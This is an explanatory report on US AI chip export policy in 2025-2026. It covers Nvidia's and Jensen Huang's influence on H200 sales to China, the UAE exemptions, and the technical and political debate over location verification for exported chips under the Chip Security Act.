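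In the July 2026 rule, BIS said it intended to "favorably review" license applications involving MGX for chips and servers in the UAE. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the arrangement corrupt the same day. She said "the UAE royal behind G42 and MGX" had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial. She was referring to Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who had spoken for the UAE when the two governments announced the Abu Dhabi campus. Citing Trump's financial disclosure, she also said he had made $263 million in connection with the World Liberty deal. Warren and other Senate Democrats called for hearings into whether the investments had influenced decisions on chips and arms sales.

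CNBC noted in *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) that the rule contained no evidence that these dealings had influenced Commerce. The department did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about Warren's statement. When asked earlier about the president's crypto businesses, the White House said that his children manage his assets in a trust and that there are no conflicts of interest. Trump can still benefit from the businesses' profits under that arrangement, however, and Warren's figure came from his own disclosure.

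The administration also had reasons for the policy unrelated to crypto. It wanted to spread American technology abroad and attract Gulf investment, and the UAE had helped it in the war with Iran. These reasons could explain the exemption for G42 without any improper influence. The sentence about MGX is harder to explain because BIS gave no reason for singling out the firm. MGX invests heavily in AI and might well need chips, but the same is true of other companies that received no such promise.

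No public evidence shows that the UAE bought its chip access through World Liberty Financial, but secrecy about the security terms makes the suspicion harder to dispel. If Commerce published what G42 agreed to and whether it has complied, Congress could judge the security case for the exemption regardless of what the president's family earned.

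## How much did Nvidia's chief executive shape the policy?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, met President Trump shortly before several of the decisions on chips for China. In December 2026 he testified under oath that he and Trump had personally bargained over the government's share of H200 sales, so he clearly influenced the size of that share. It is less clear that he persuaded Trump to allow the sales. Several officials had their own reasons for wanting them, and Trump refused to let Nvidia sell its newest chips to China.

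### Meetings and decisions

According to *Jensen Huang reveals details of Trump relationship in closed-door testimony* (Mollman, 2026), Huang told House investigators on December 1, 2026 that Trump and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were his two main contacts in the administration. He said he had spoken with Trump a handful of times over a year, usually by phone, and had met Lutnick about as often. He was describing the period before October 2026, when a controversy over Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer suspected of diverting chips, became public.

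Some of his earlier meetings with Trump became public at the time. The table lists four from 2025 and what the government did next.

| Contact with Trump | What followed | Result for Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner at Mar-a-Lago, early April | License requirement for the H20, April 9 | Lost its main chip for China |
| White House meeting, July 10 | Decision to allow H20 sales again, July 14 | Got what it wanted |
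| White House meeting, early August | H20 licenses, with an expected 15% payment | Got licenses, at a price |
| Meeting on December 3 | Decision to allow H200 sales for 25%, December 8 | Got a better chip approved, at a higher price |

The July and December meetings each came within a week of a decision that Nvidia wanted, but the April dinner shows that such timing can be misleading. NPR reported on April 9 that the administration had dropped its plan to restrict the H20 after Huang dined at Trump's Florida club. The same day, the government told Nvidia that it would need a license. If officials had dropped the plan, the dinner would have looked decisive.

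An approaching decision can also cause a meeting. A chief executive has the most reason to ask for one when a decision about his products is close, so meetings would cluster before decisions even if they didn't affect the outcome.

Records of the conversations would be better evidence, but there may not be many. Huang said he usually took Trump's calls alone and routinely deleted messages. He couldn't recall whether he had deleted any exchanged with Trump or Lutnick. Investigators therefore have to rely heavily on what the participants say.

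### Bargaining over the H200

Huang gave his fullest account of the H200 deal in the same interview. Trump first asked for 50% of the proceeds, Huang suggested 15%, and Trump settled on 25% (Cameron, 2026, *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says*). Trump had also lowered his demand for the H20, from 20% to 15%.

Halving the government's share would have saved Nvidia $600 million on the $2.4 billion of licensed sales it reported for one quarter. Cameron reports that the Commerce Department approved the sale of nearly 580,000 H200s to Chinese companies. If Nvidia had sold them all for $40,000 each, the lower share would have saved it $5.8 billion. The actual savings would be smaller, because the tariff applies to the chips' import value.

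Huang's testimony is strong evidence that he helped set the price, because he was describing under oath his own part in the negotiation. It is weaker evidence of why Trump was willing to sell. According to Huang, Trump already saw the sales as an "opportunity for the United States", and Huang accepted the terms Trump chose. Huang called access to China "a big gift" and estimated that the market Nvidia had left was worth about $100 billion a year.

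The order of events is also revealing. Trump and Huang agreed on a price at least five weeks before BIS published the security conditions.

### The ballroom donation

Nvidia also helped pay for Trump's new White House ballroom. Someone from the White House asked the company for $25 million in October 2025, according to Novaknown's *Nvidia Paid $25M for Trump's Ballroom* (2026). Nvidia paid and asked the White House not to name the company as a donor. Trump approved the H200 sales about two months later. Huang testified that he didn't know who had asked for the money, but that it wasn't Trump and, as far as he knew, wasn't Lutnick.

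Even without an explicit exchange, a company would find it hard to refuse such a request while the president was deciding whether it could sell its products. Rep. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang's testimony showed that the administration had put national security "up for sale".

But the donation did not get Nvidia everything it wanted. Within weeks of the request, Trump refused to let the company sell its B30A chip to China. Amazon and Microsoft also gave money for the ballroom, and that autumn they opposed Nvidia in a fight over chip legislation.

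In *What Trump Did After the Nvidia Warnings*, Barber (2026) proposes a useful test of whether officials treated Nvidia differently from other companies that wanted to sell advanced chips to China. AMD, the obvious comparison, received much the same treatment for both its MI308 and its MI325X.

This makes a special favor to Nvidia less likely, but Nvidia's money or access could still have changed the policy for everyone. BIS bases its rules on performance figures, so AMD could have benefited from a change that Huang won.

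### The GAIN AI Act

Huang's other important success that year was in Congress. Under the proposed Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act, a chipmaker seeking a license to sell advanced AI chips to China or another arms-embargoed country would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American customers first and had no backlog of American orders.

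Sen. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the bill, and Sen. Elizabeth Warren backed it. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025. Microsoft, Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic supported Banks's bill. All three need large numbers of chips, so they would have gained from priority over Chinese buyers, although Anthropic has also long argued for tight export controls on security grounds.

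Nvidia said that it never deprived American customers to serve anyone else, and that the bill would restrict competition worldwide. Huang said the bill would harm the United States even more than the AI Diffusion Rule. If Nvidia already put Americans first, it should have been easy for the company to make the certification truthfully. Nvidia had a better argument about the burden of proof. With chips in short supply, almost any sale to China could delay some American order, and a rival could hold up exports by placing its own orders.

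The White House also opposed the measure, and congressional leaders left it out of the final defense bill in early December 2025. When Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, Banks said Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Banks then asked about the company's new support for limits: "now you're saying you're for it?" Huang replied that he did not recall the comment.

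The $5 million is hard to attribute to one bill because companies disclose their total lobbying costs and the subjects they lobbied on, but not what they spent on each bill. Even if Nvidia spent the whole amount on the GAIN AI Act, it was only about 0.2% of the H200 revenue it later reported for a single quarter.

It is also unclear how much the lobbying mattered. Republicans controlled both chambers and had reason to avoid a fight with a Republican president over a bill they needed to pass. White House opposition alone might therefore have been enough to defeat the measure. But if Huang helped persuade the White House to oppose it, his influence was greater than the lobbying figure suggests.

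After the bill was defeated, the administration adopted a weaker version of the same idea. The H200 rule's certification about American orders was close to what Banks had proposed, but BIS could interpret it loosely and change it without asking Congress.

### Decisions that went against Nvidia

Trump's refusal to let Nvidia sell Blackwell-class chips to China was the clearest limit on Huang's influence. Nvidia wanted to sell one of these chips, the B30A, and Trump had considered discussing it with China's president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025. The Wall Street Journal reported that senior officials, including Lutnick and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, talked him out of it. If so, Lutnick opposed Huang on the most valuable decision of the year, despite being one of his two main contacts in the administration.

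The administration kept to that position in public. After the December 2026 hearing, a White House spokesman said that the most advanced chips "must go to" American companies (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Huang argued at the hearing that Nvidia should be able to sell older generations abroad if the government allowed it. That was close to the existing policy, but he had not given up on selling newer chips. He had told the House investigators that Nvidia would "of course comply" if the government asked for 25% of Blackwell sales too.

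Congress was meanwhile moving to take the decision away from Trump. Mills (2026) reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that the two companies lobbied the administration in September 2026 to remove or soften the China chip provisions in the new defense bill. The provisions included the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban Blackwell-class sales to China for at least 18 months. Lobbying had worked against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, but this time it was failing. Faisal reports that on December 3 the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act to the bill.

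BIS also tightened its own rules in November 2026, restricting Nvidia's customers even though Trump was publicly defending Huang at the time.

### Other explanations for the policy

Some officials, including Lutnick and David Sacks, sincerely believed that the United States gained from selling its chips abroad. The administration used similar reasoning with the Gulf states and in its AI exports program, so the argument was not just an excuse for Nvidia's sales to China.

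However, Huang had long made the same argument. He says restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). An official who agreed with him might have reached that view independently or learned it from him. If we treat the officials' beliefs and Huang's persuasion as rival explanations, we may therefore mistake beliefs he shaped for evidence against his influence.

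The influence of the trade talks is easier to separate from Huang's. Lutnick linked the H20 reversal to the talks, which also led BIS to suspend its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. The administration was apparently willing to trade away export controls that had little to do with Nvidia. The talks explain the H20 reversal at least as convincingly as Huang's July meeting does.

This explanation works less well for the H200. By December 2025 Beijing had discouraged its companies from buying the H20, and it soon restricted the H200 too, which suggests that Chinese officials did not see the sale as a valuable concession. Nvidia's interest in the sale was clearer than Beijing's, so Huang's lobbying probably mattered more here.

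Other explanations focus on Trump's interests. *Trump hands the tech bros control over policy* (Porter, 2026) notes that the president owns Nvidia stock and suggests that the administration considers the company indispensable to American AI. *Trump's Big Bet on Jensen Huang* (Spiering, 2026) argues that Trump's relationship with Huang increasingly supports the president's economic vision. Owning the stock gives Trump a financial reason to favor Nvidia, but it doesn't easily explain why he blocked the Blackwell sales, which would have been worth more to shareholders.

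Press reports described differences between Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent over chip exports to China, according to China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026). When advisers disagree, a businessman who can speak to the president alone may have more influence than he would in a formal review where each department must state its position.

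Other chief executives have had less success with Trump on AI. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Amazon's founder and former chief executive, Jeff Bezos, have also courted him, but experts believe Huang carries disproportionate weight, according to The News International's *Why Trump trusts Jensen Huang over AI safety warnings* (2026). In September 2026 Trump phoned Huang from the stage of a technology conference while dismissing fears about AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued publicly against selling powerful chips to China but has not persuaded the administration to stop the H200 sales.

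### Trump's part in Huang's return

The relationship also gave Trump influence over Nvidia. On November 10, 2026, Trump called Huang and urged him to fight for his job, according to New York Times reporting summarized by Barber. Huang resigned two days later amid the Megaspeed controversy and returned as chief executive after 11 days. He testified that Trump called him twice more during his absence.

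Accounts differ on who spoke to the board. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return* that Trump said directors had asked him for assurances about national security. But Rep. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who questioned Huang in private, said Huang had testified that Vice President JD Vance made the call, as Yee (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang Reveals That Vance, Not Trump, Made Call to Nvidia Board*. At the Senate hearing, Huang said Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the directors. Trump and Vance may both have spoken to the board, and Huang may not have known about every call.

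Trump told CNBC that "we have to protect our geniuses", according to the interview text in ChinaTechNews.com's *Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO* (2026). Nvidia's directors could hardly ignore Trump's preference when choosing a chief executive, because his administration controlled the company's export licenses. They might have reinstated Huang anyway, since he had built the company.

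Trump has also said that he considered having the government take a stake in Nvidia. That would give the government a financial interest in the company's sales beyond the 25% payment, while BIS still decides which of those sales are safe.

### Nvidia's new position on legislation

Nvidia had campaigned against the GAIN AI Act, but after the scandal it began to say that Congress should limit which chips companies may export and how many. Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was more cautious. He said that America should always get the most advanced chips first, and more of them than any other country, but he did not ask Congress to write this into law. He said the government sets policy and Nvidia's job is to comply.

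The change came when Nvidia had little to lose by it. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress was moving toward a consensus on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia could no longer expect to keep every restriction out of the defense bill, but it could still hope to influence the details.

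A statute could even help Nvidia. If Congress clearly allowed sales below a certain limit, the company would have less need to negotiate with a president who might start by asking for half the proceeds. It could also plan its products around a limit that would not change with the next round of trade talks.

Limits on chips and quantities would not be a hardware mandate, though. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, but he said some customers and countries might not accept it. On November 30, Nvidia announced that it would require the software for neoclouds (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. Because this requirement is a commercial term that no law or regulation mandates, Nvidia could still drop it.

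## How can a chip's location be checked, and what are the objections to requiring it?

In 2025 Jensen Huang said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", although journalists and prosecutors had already described several smuggling networks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. On December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as Mollman (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

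Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, told Transformer that in a typical smuggling case, a shell company or distributor in a country such as Malaysia imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The original exporter's paperwork may be accurate, so regulators need a way to check where the chips are afterwards. The Chip Security Act would allow location checks through facility inspections, company statements or signals from the chips themselves, according to Newsroom America.

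### Inspections and company records

An inspector can visit a data center, count the chips and compare a sample of serial numbers with a list. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate such visits as highly effective but costly, and would reserve them for risky exports because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology. The inspector also needs a reliable list, but BIS's records show how many chips a company has received over time, which may differ from how many it has now. The agency's ordinary recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs. Its program for approved data center operators did require them, but BIS has deleted that program.

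Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026 prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly filled a site with non-working replicas, bearing manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace servers that had already left. One of them posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works and to check the identities of the people who show them around.

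Even an honest inspection shows only where chips are on that day. The Information reported in 2025 that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had obtained chips from data centers in other countries, where workers dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China after server makers had inspected the chips. GeoComply's *The Chip Security Act* (2026), a paper by an advocacy group and a company that sells location technology, cites this report as evidence that occasional checks are not enough.

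Video inspections are cheaper. Staff carry a camera through the data center while a remote auditor tells them where to go and which server to open. AI can now generate convincing live video, so the auditor's instructions have to be unpredictable.

BIS could also pick a chip at random and give its owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy. An owner who had already sent the chip to China would struggle to do that. The disruption should be small, because data centers replace chips routinely. Researchers who followed 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year. But BIS would need a registry of chips and their owners, and embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a fake.

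Company statements are the least intrusive option. A company attests that its chips are where it said they would be, and an auditor can check this by tracing a sample through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of document checks as low because companies can forge papers and hide their ownership. Nvidia and the server makers sell partly through a few large distributors, which supply many small resellers around the world. Document checks could catch an American company that sold directly to a prohibited buyer, but they would probably miss a sale by a reseller several steps later.

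### Measuring distance by delay

The third option, delay-based location verification, relies on the time a signal takes to reach a chip and return. It requires a chip that holds its own secret cryptographic key and a trusted server at a known place, which researchers call a landmark server. One check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, a random number that it has not used before.
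2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back.
3. The server verifies the signature, which shows that the reply came from that particular chip. Nobody could have prepared the reply in advance, because the number was new.
4. The server uses the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply to calculate how far away the chip could be.

The calculation is

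maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

The formula divides by two because the signal travels to the chip and back. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal traveled at most 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* gives the same formula using the one-way time.

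The result is an upper limit on the distance, so a fast reply is much more informative than a slow one. Every extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the limit, whether the signal spent it traveling, waiting in a congested network or waiting for the chip to compute a signature. Internet traffic also takes indirect routes. IAPS found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. A 356-millisecond round trip gives a limit of 35,600 kilometers, which would not narrow down the chip's location because no two places on Earth are more than about 20,000 kilometers apart.

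Regulators can set a deadline for a chip's reply and treat its location as unconfirmed if it misses the deadline. The right deadline depends on how far the server is from the nearest place where the chip is prohibited.

| Server location | Place to rule out | Approximate distance | Deadline at fiber speed | Deadline at the speed of light in a vacuum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gdansk, Poland | Kaliningrad, Russia | 100 km | 1 ms | 0.7 ms |
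| Seoul, South Korea | Qingdao, China | 600 km | 6 ms | 4 ms |
| Singapore | Hainan, China | 2,000 km | 20 ms | 13 ms |

A chip in Kuala Lumpur is about 300 kilometers from a server in Singapore, so a round trip through fiber takes at least 3 milliseconds. The server can still rule out Hainan if indirect routes and congestion add no more than 17 milliseconds. For a chip in Gdansk, the margin is less than a millisecond, even with a server in the same city.

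The last column gives a deadline for regulators who worry about radio or satellite links that are faster than fiber. No signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, so a chip in a prohibited place can't meet this deadline. But many properly located chips would also miss it. Based on a moderate amount of experimentation with real network data, IAPS estimated that such failures might occur in more than half of cases.

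With several servers, regulators can draw a circle around each and look for the chip where the circles overlap. IAPS puts the precision of delay-based methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending mainly on the calculation and how many servers are nearby. A few servers per continent would be enough for the Americas, Africa, Australia and Western Europe, which are far from China and Russia. East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia would need many more, perhaps one for each major city or subregion.

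GPS can be accurate to within a few meters, but its signals may not reach chips inside a data center and are easy to fake. One device that researchers built to fake them cost about $200, and a University of Texas at Austin team used false signals to steer an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments detecting it. Newer satellite services that authenticate their signals may offer better protection, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025).

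A delay check works only while a chip is running and connected to a network. It could not have located the H200s that were waiting in Hong Kong for Chinese import approval if they were still in their boxes. Smugglers could also keep stolen chips from replying, so the main warning sign would often be a missing reply. To notice one, regulators would need a registry of which chips exist and where each should be. They would also have to follow up, because a chip that doesn't reply may be broken, in storage or on a private network.

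### What the demonstrations have shown

Researchers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the design used landmark servers on Google Cloud Run, a commercial service, so it did not require purpose-built infrastructure. Avellar and Grunewald describe the prototype as rudimentary, and neither account gives an error rate. The demonstration shows that a chip already on the market can take part in such a check, but not how often a large system would put a chip in the wrong country or fail to confirm one in the right country.

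Published error figures come from tests on equipment other than AI chips. In 2022, Kohls and Diaz used round-trip times to locate general-purpose computers in the Nym network, which had thousands of members, and reported a median error of 60 kilometers. In simulated attacks, their system could detect and filter out false timings when up to 20% of the computers were malicious. The result is still relevant to AI chips because the delays come mostly from the network between the machines.

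*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports a smaller test concerning GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip that Nvidia sells). The researchers measured round-trip times to a rented machine and checked them against its true location and 11 false ones around the world. The times were consistent with the true location and ruled out nine of the false ones, but two false locations remained possible. One of the 169 measuring points also recorded an impossibly short time because its registered location was wrong. Landmark servers therefore need checking too, and GeoComply proposes that they regularly test one another.

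Existing chips have much of what a delay check requires. The H100 contains a private key. Reuters reported in May 2025 that independent experts agreed with Rep. Bill Foster that much of the tracking technology was already built into Nvidia's chips. Chipmakers would have to update the chips' firmware (the low-level software stored on them) to let them answer landmark servers. IAPS has estimated that this could take as little as six months.

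A new chip design might still be necessary, mainly for security. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well the H100 protects its key, and estimates that better-protected chips would take at least two years to develop. A separate device beside the chip could be ready sooner, after one to two years of development and another year of production and installation. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by its physical characteristics, so that someone who extracted its key could not impersonate it. They re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

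Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly uses something similar to track its own AI chips across its data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. This is a useful precedent for the engineering but a weaker one for security, because Alphabet owns both the chips and the buildings, while a system for exported chips has to work even when the owner may want it to fail.

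### How Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works

Nvidia announced its Fleet Intelligence service in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest (2026). The service now covers more than 100,000 data center chips, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The customer installs a small program on the servers that contain the chips. In its technical introduction, Nvidia says the program records power use, temperature, errors, software versions and how busy each chip is, then sends the data to Nvidia's cloud. The program can't change the servers' settings, and Nvidia has published its source code so that customers can see what it collects. Customers view the results on a dashboard, grouped by the location under which they enrolled each machine.

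The service also checks whether anyone has altered the chip. Each day, or whenever the customer asks, the chip signs a description of its firmware and settings. Nvidia compares the description with the one it expects and returns a pass or a fail.

According to TechInformed, Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia's software could estimate which country a chip was in, partly from the time it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) describes the working service in similar terms, but Nvidia's introduction does not mention measuring distance by delay. Fleet Intelligence thus appears to combine the customer's own records with a rough delay-based estimate, though its accuracy is unclear.

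The customer and Nvidia both see the data. According to Stanciuc, the government uses the records in BIS audits but does not monitor the chips continuously.

Fleet Intelligence covers only chips whose owners have installed it, and 100,000 chips is about a sixth of the number of H200s reportedly stuck in Hong Kong. It also measures how heavily a chip is used but doesn't identify who is renting it, so it can't detect remote use by a prohibited customer.

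The signed checks are also available only on Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. Fleet Intelligence can monitor an H200, but it can't verify cryptographically that the chip is genuine and unaltered, so any check on an H200 depends more on trusting the server that the customer controls. This gap is significant because the H200 is the most powerful chip that the administration has allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The gap may reflect Blackwell's stronger built-in verification, which Tom's Hardware describes. But the H100 demonstration suggests that Nvidia could offer a basic location check for the older generation too.

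Nvidia first presented the software mainly as a tool for managing large numbers of chips and said any location check would be optional, according to Outlook Business' *Nvidia Tests Optional Software to Verify Where its AI Chips are Running*. It now requires some foreign cloud companies to use the software. In his Senate testimony, Huang said he had come to recognize that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

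### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In July 2025, the association and other trade groups had asked lawmakers to complete a full technical review before legislating.

That is hard to reconcile with the private assurances Foster says he received from Nvidia. Foster, who designed computer chips during an earlier career as a physicist, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had responded "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America. His account remains unconfirmed, but the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, pointed out that Nvidia had also described software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop".

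The two sides may be talking about different things. Nvidia's engineers could be confident that a chip can answer a timed challenge, while the association doubts that the system would work reliably for millions of chips in dozens of countries. The trade groups said the technology must be "validated at a global deployment scale" before it is required. The Action Fund replied that this is circular, because hardly anyone would deploy it on that scale without a requirement.

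Nvidia's own rollout has since weakened the association's argument that the basic technology is untested, since the company monitors more than 100,000 chips. The association's argument about false alarms is stronger. If a requirement covered a million chips and 1% failed a monthly check for innocent reasons, someone would have to investigate 10,000 cases a month. Repeated checks and more servers could reduce that number, but no published test shows by how much.

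Critics also objected that the bill as introduced would have required tracking within 180 days of becoming law, when major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years. This objection is persuasive if the law requires new hardware, but much less so if a firmware update is enough. The House committee's version sets a longer deadline and allows inspections as an option, so the Commerce Department could carry out the law even if delay checks proved unreliable.

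### What would it cost?

Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of developing the firmware at under $1 million and the cost of a landmark network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 each. IAPS also suggested that a basic system could cost less than $1 million in total over several years, presumably with far fewer servers. Using existing cloud servers might lower the cost further.

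Even the highest of these figures, $12.5 million, is small for the industry. Nvidia's data center business took in that much revenue about every 15 minutes in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

The estimates don't include investigations after a failed check, which could easily cost more than the servers. Buyers would also spend time keeping a registry current and explaining why chips had moved or gone offline. The trade groups' claim that the requirements are "burdensome" is therefore more plausible for a small cloud company than for Nvidia. Still, IAPS argues that better tracking could save companies money if it allowed the government to relax license requirements for whole countries.

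### Could it create new weaknesses?

Any feature that answers messages from outside gives hackers another target. A mandatory check would add such a feature to every covered chip, so a flaw in it could affect a large share of the world's AI computing power. The chips' location records would also need protection, because they would interest thieves and foreign intelligence agencies.

The severity of these risks depends on the design. A delay check can confirm a chip's location without sending any of the owner's data, according to *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), written for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports the bill. Fleet Intelligence, the service Nvidia chose to build, sends much more, including how busy each chip is. A government requirement limited to signed replies and timings would therefore be less intrusive than Fleet Intelligence.

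Supporters of the bill sometimes exaggerate how well the method resists tampering. Dorsey and GeoComply argue that a cheater can only slow a signal down, which makes the chip appear farther away. That is true when the limit on the chip's distance is based on the speed of light in a vacuum, if the key stays secret and nobody has compromised the landmark server. More precise estimates assume typical internet speeds, and IAPS warns that a well-equipped adversary might have faster connections.

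IAPS nevertheless favors adding the checks. It expects them to deter companies that fear getting caught and to make smuggling more expensive for everyone else. It compares an imperfect system to a spam filter, which is worth having even though some spam gets through. That standard is reasonable for export enforcement, where the alternative is often paperwork, but it would be too low if the government relied on the checks to justify exports it would otherwise refuse.

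### China's summons and Nvidia's reply

The dispute over trust became public at the end of July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20 chip. The Trump administration had decided to allow H20 sales again about two weeks earlier. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the regulator said Nvidia had mature technology to track, locate and remotely disable its chips, according to Fortune (2025). It also referred to the proposal in Congress to require tracking in advanced chips sold abroad.

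That proposal was not evidence about the H20, because Congress had not passed it and Nvidia had designed the chip before lawmakers introduced it. But the H20 belongs to the same generation as the H100, so the regulator's concern about location had some basis. The chip could probably take part in a delay check if someone installed the right software. But a signing key doesn't report anything by itself, and it can't turn a chip off.

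Nvidia responded in early August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). It added that there was "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor". The statement was aimed at Washington as well as Beijing, since Nvidia noted that some American policymakers and commentators had suggested adding kill switches to exported chips.

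### Is a location check a backdoor?

A backdoor is a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal protections, and a kill switch lets someone disable a device remotely. A delay check need not include either. The server sends a number and the chip returns a signature, which doesn't let anyone read the owner's data or control the chip. If the manufacturer discloses the feature and publishes the code, the feature isn't hidden. The Chip Security Act did not require a backdoor or a kill switch, as Transformer also concluded.

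Nvidia's later conduct also supports this distinction. Four months after its statement, Nvidia was showing customers its own location software, and it stressed that the program was not a hidden function and that customers installed it themselves. Nvidia evidently didn't consider checking a chip's location to be the kind of access it had condemned.

But a buyer who accepts the distinction can still object, because the location check would serve the US government's interests rather than the buyer's. The buyer might also reasonably wonder whether stricter controls would follow. IAPS discusses "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip if regulators could not verify its location. Foster's original plan in 2025 included preventing unlicensed chips from starting up. In November 2026 he said he would introduce a bill in the new year to require a license to operate advanced chips. The system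 would verify the license before a chip could connect. Whoever controlled the licenses could shut off a chip by refusing to renew its license, so such a system would include a kill switch in the ordinary sense of the term.

Congress could reduce this concern by limiting a location requirement to reporting and prohibiting its use to disable chips. A later Congress could remove the limit, but buyers would at least have advance notice. They would have less assurance if the Commerce Department could expand the requirement by regulation.

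### Would buyers go elsewhere?

The commercial objection is that foreign customers would avoid American chips that report their location and buy from Chinese suppliers such as Huawei instead. That would also undermine the administration's goal of spreading American technology. China's reaction to the H20 shows that the risk is real, although Beijing had other reasons to discourage purchases, such as building up its own chipmakers.

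Buyers outside China may be more accepting of location checks. G42 in Abu Dhabi announced plans for a system to track its own American chips because it wanted more of them. Transformer found in 2025 that Huawei's chips were still well behind Nvidia's in quality and supply, so a customer who needs the best chips has few alternatives to Nvidia. A customer with nothing to hide may also prefer a location check to a long wait for an export license.

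If Nvidia alone tracked its chips voluntarily, a wary customer could buy from AMD instead, but if the law required every American exporter to track chips, that customer's alternatives would be mostly Chinese. Nvidia therefore has some commercial reason to prefer a common rule to a promise that only it has made.

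## How did location verification get into the defense bill?

The Trump administration endorsed the idea of location verification in July 2025, two months after lawmakers introduced a bill to require it. In its AI Action Plan, the White House recommended that the Commerce Department, the National Security Council and the White House science office work with industry to explore how new and existing location features could help keep advanced AI chips out of countries of concern. The White House set no deadline and did not ask for a regulation.

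The administration published little on the subject over the next sixteen months. BIS drafted a rule named after the plan but withdrew it from White House review in March 2026. It did not require electronic location checks when it opened H200 sales to China that January, or when it exempted Emirati buyers from licensing in July. Nvidia made the most practical progress, with software it developed as a commercial service. Officials may have done more in private, and the recommendation to "explore" the idea was easy to satisfy. But lawmakers who wanted a binding requirement had to write one themselves.

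### The original bill

Sen. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act on May 8, 2025, and Rep. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version a week later. Four Republicans and four Democrats sponsored the House version, *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Cotton's version, the *Chip Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), was short and fairly strict. It covered the AI chips and computers that BIS lists under codes 3A090 and 4A090, and some closely related products. It would have given Commerce 180 days after enactment to require that these products be "outfitted with chip security mechanisms that implement location verification" before export to any foreign country.

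The mechanism had to be in place before export, so a later visit by an inspector would not have met that requirement. Because software would have counted, chipmakers might have complied by updating existing products. The requirement would still have been a hardware mandate, since every exported chip would have needed a particular capability.

Cotton's version also required companies with an export license or other authorization to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information about diversion or tampering. That included a chip in the wrong place or with the wrong user, and any attempt to disable or fool the location check.

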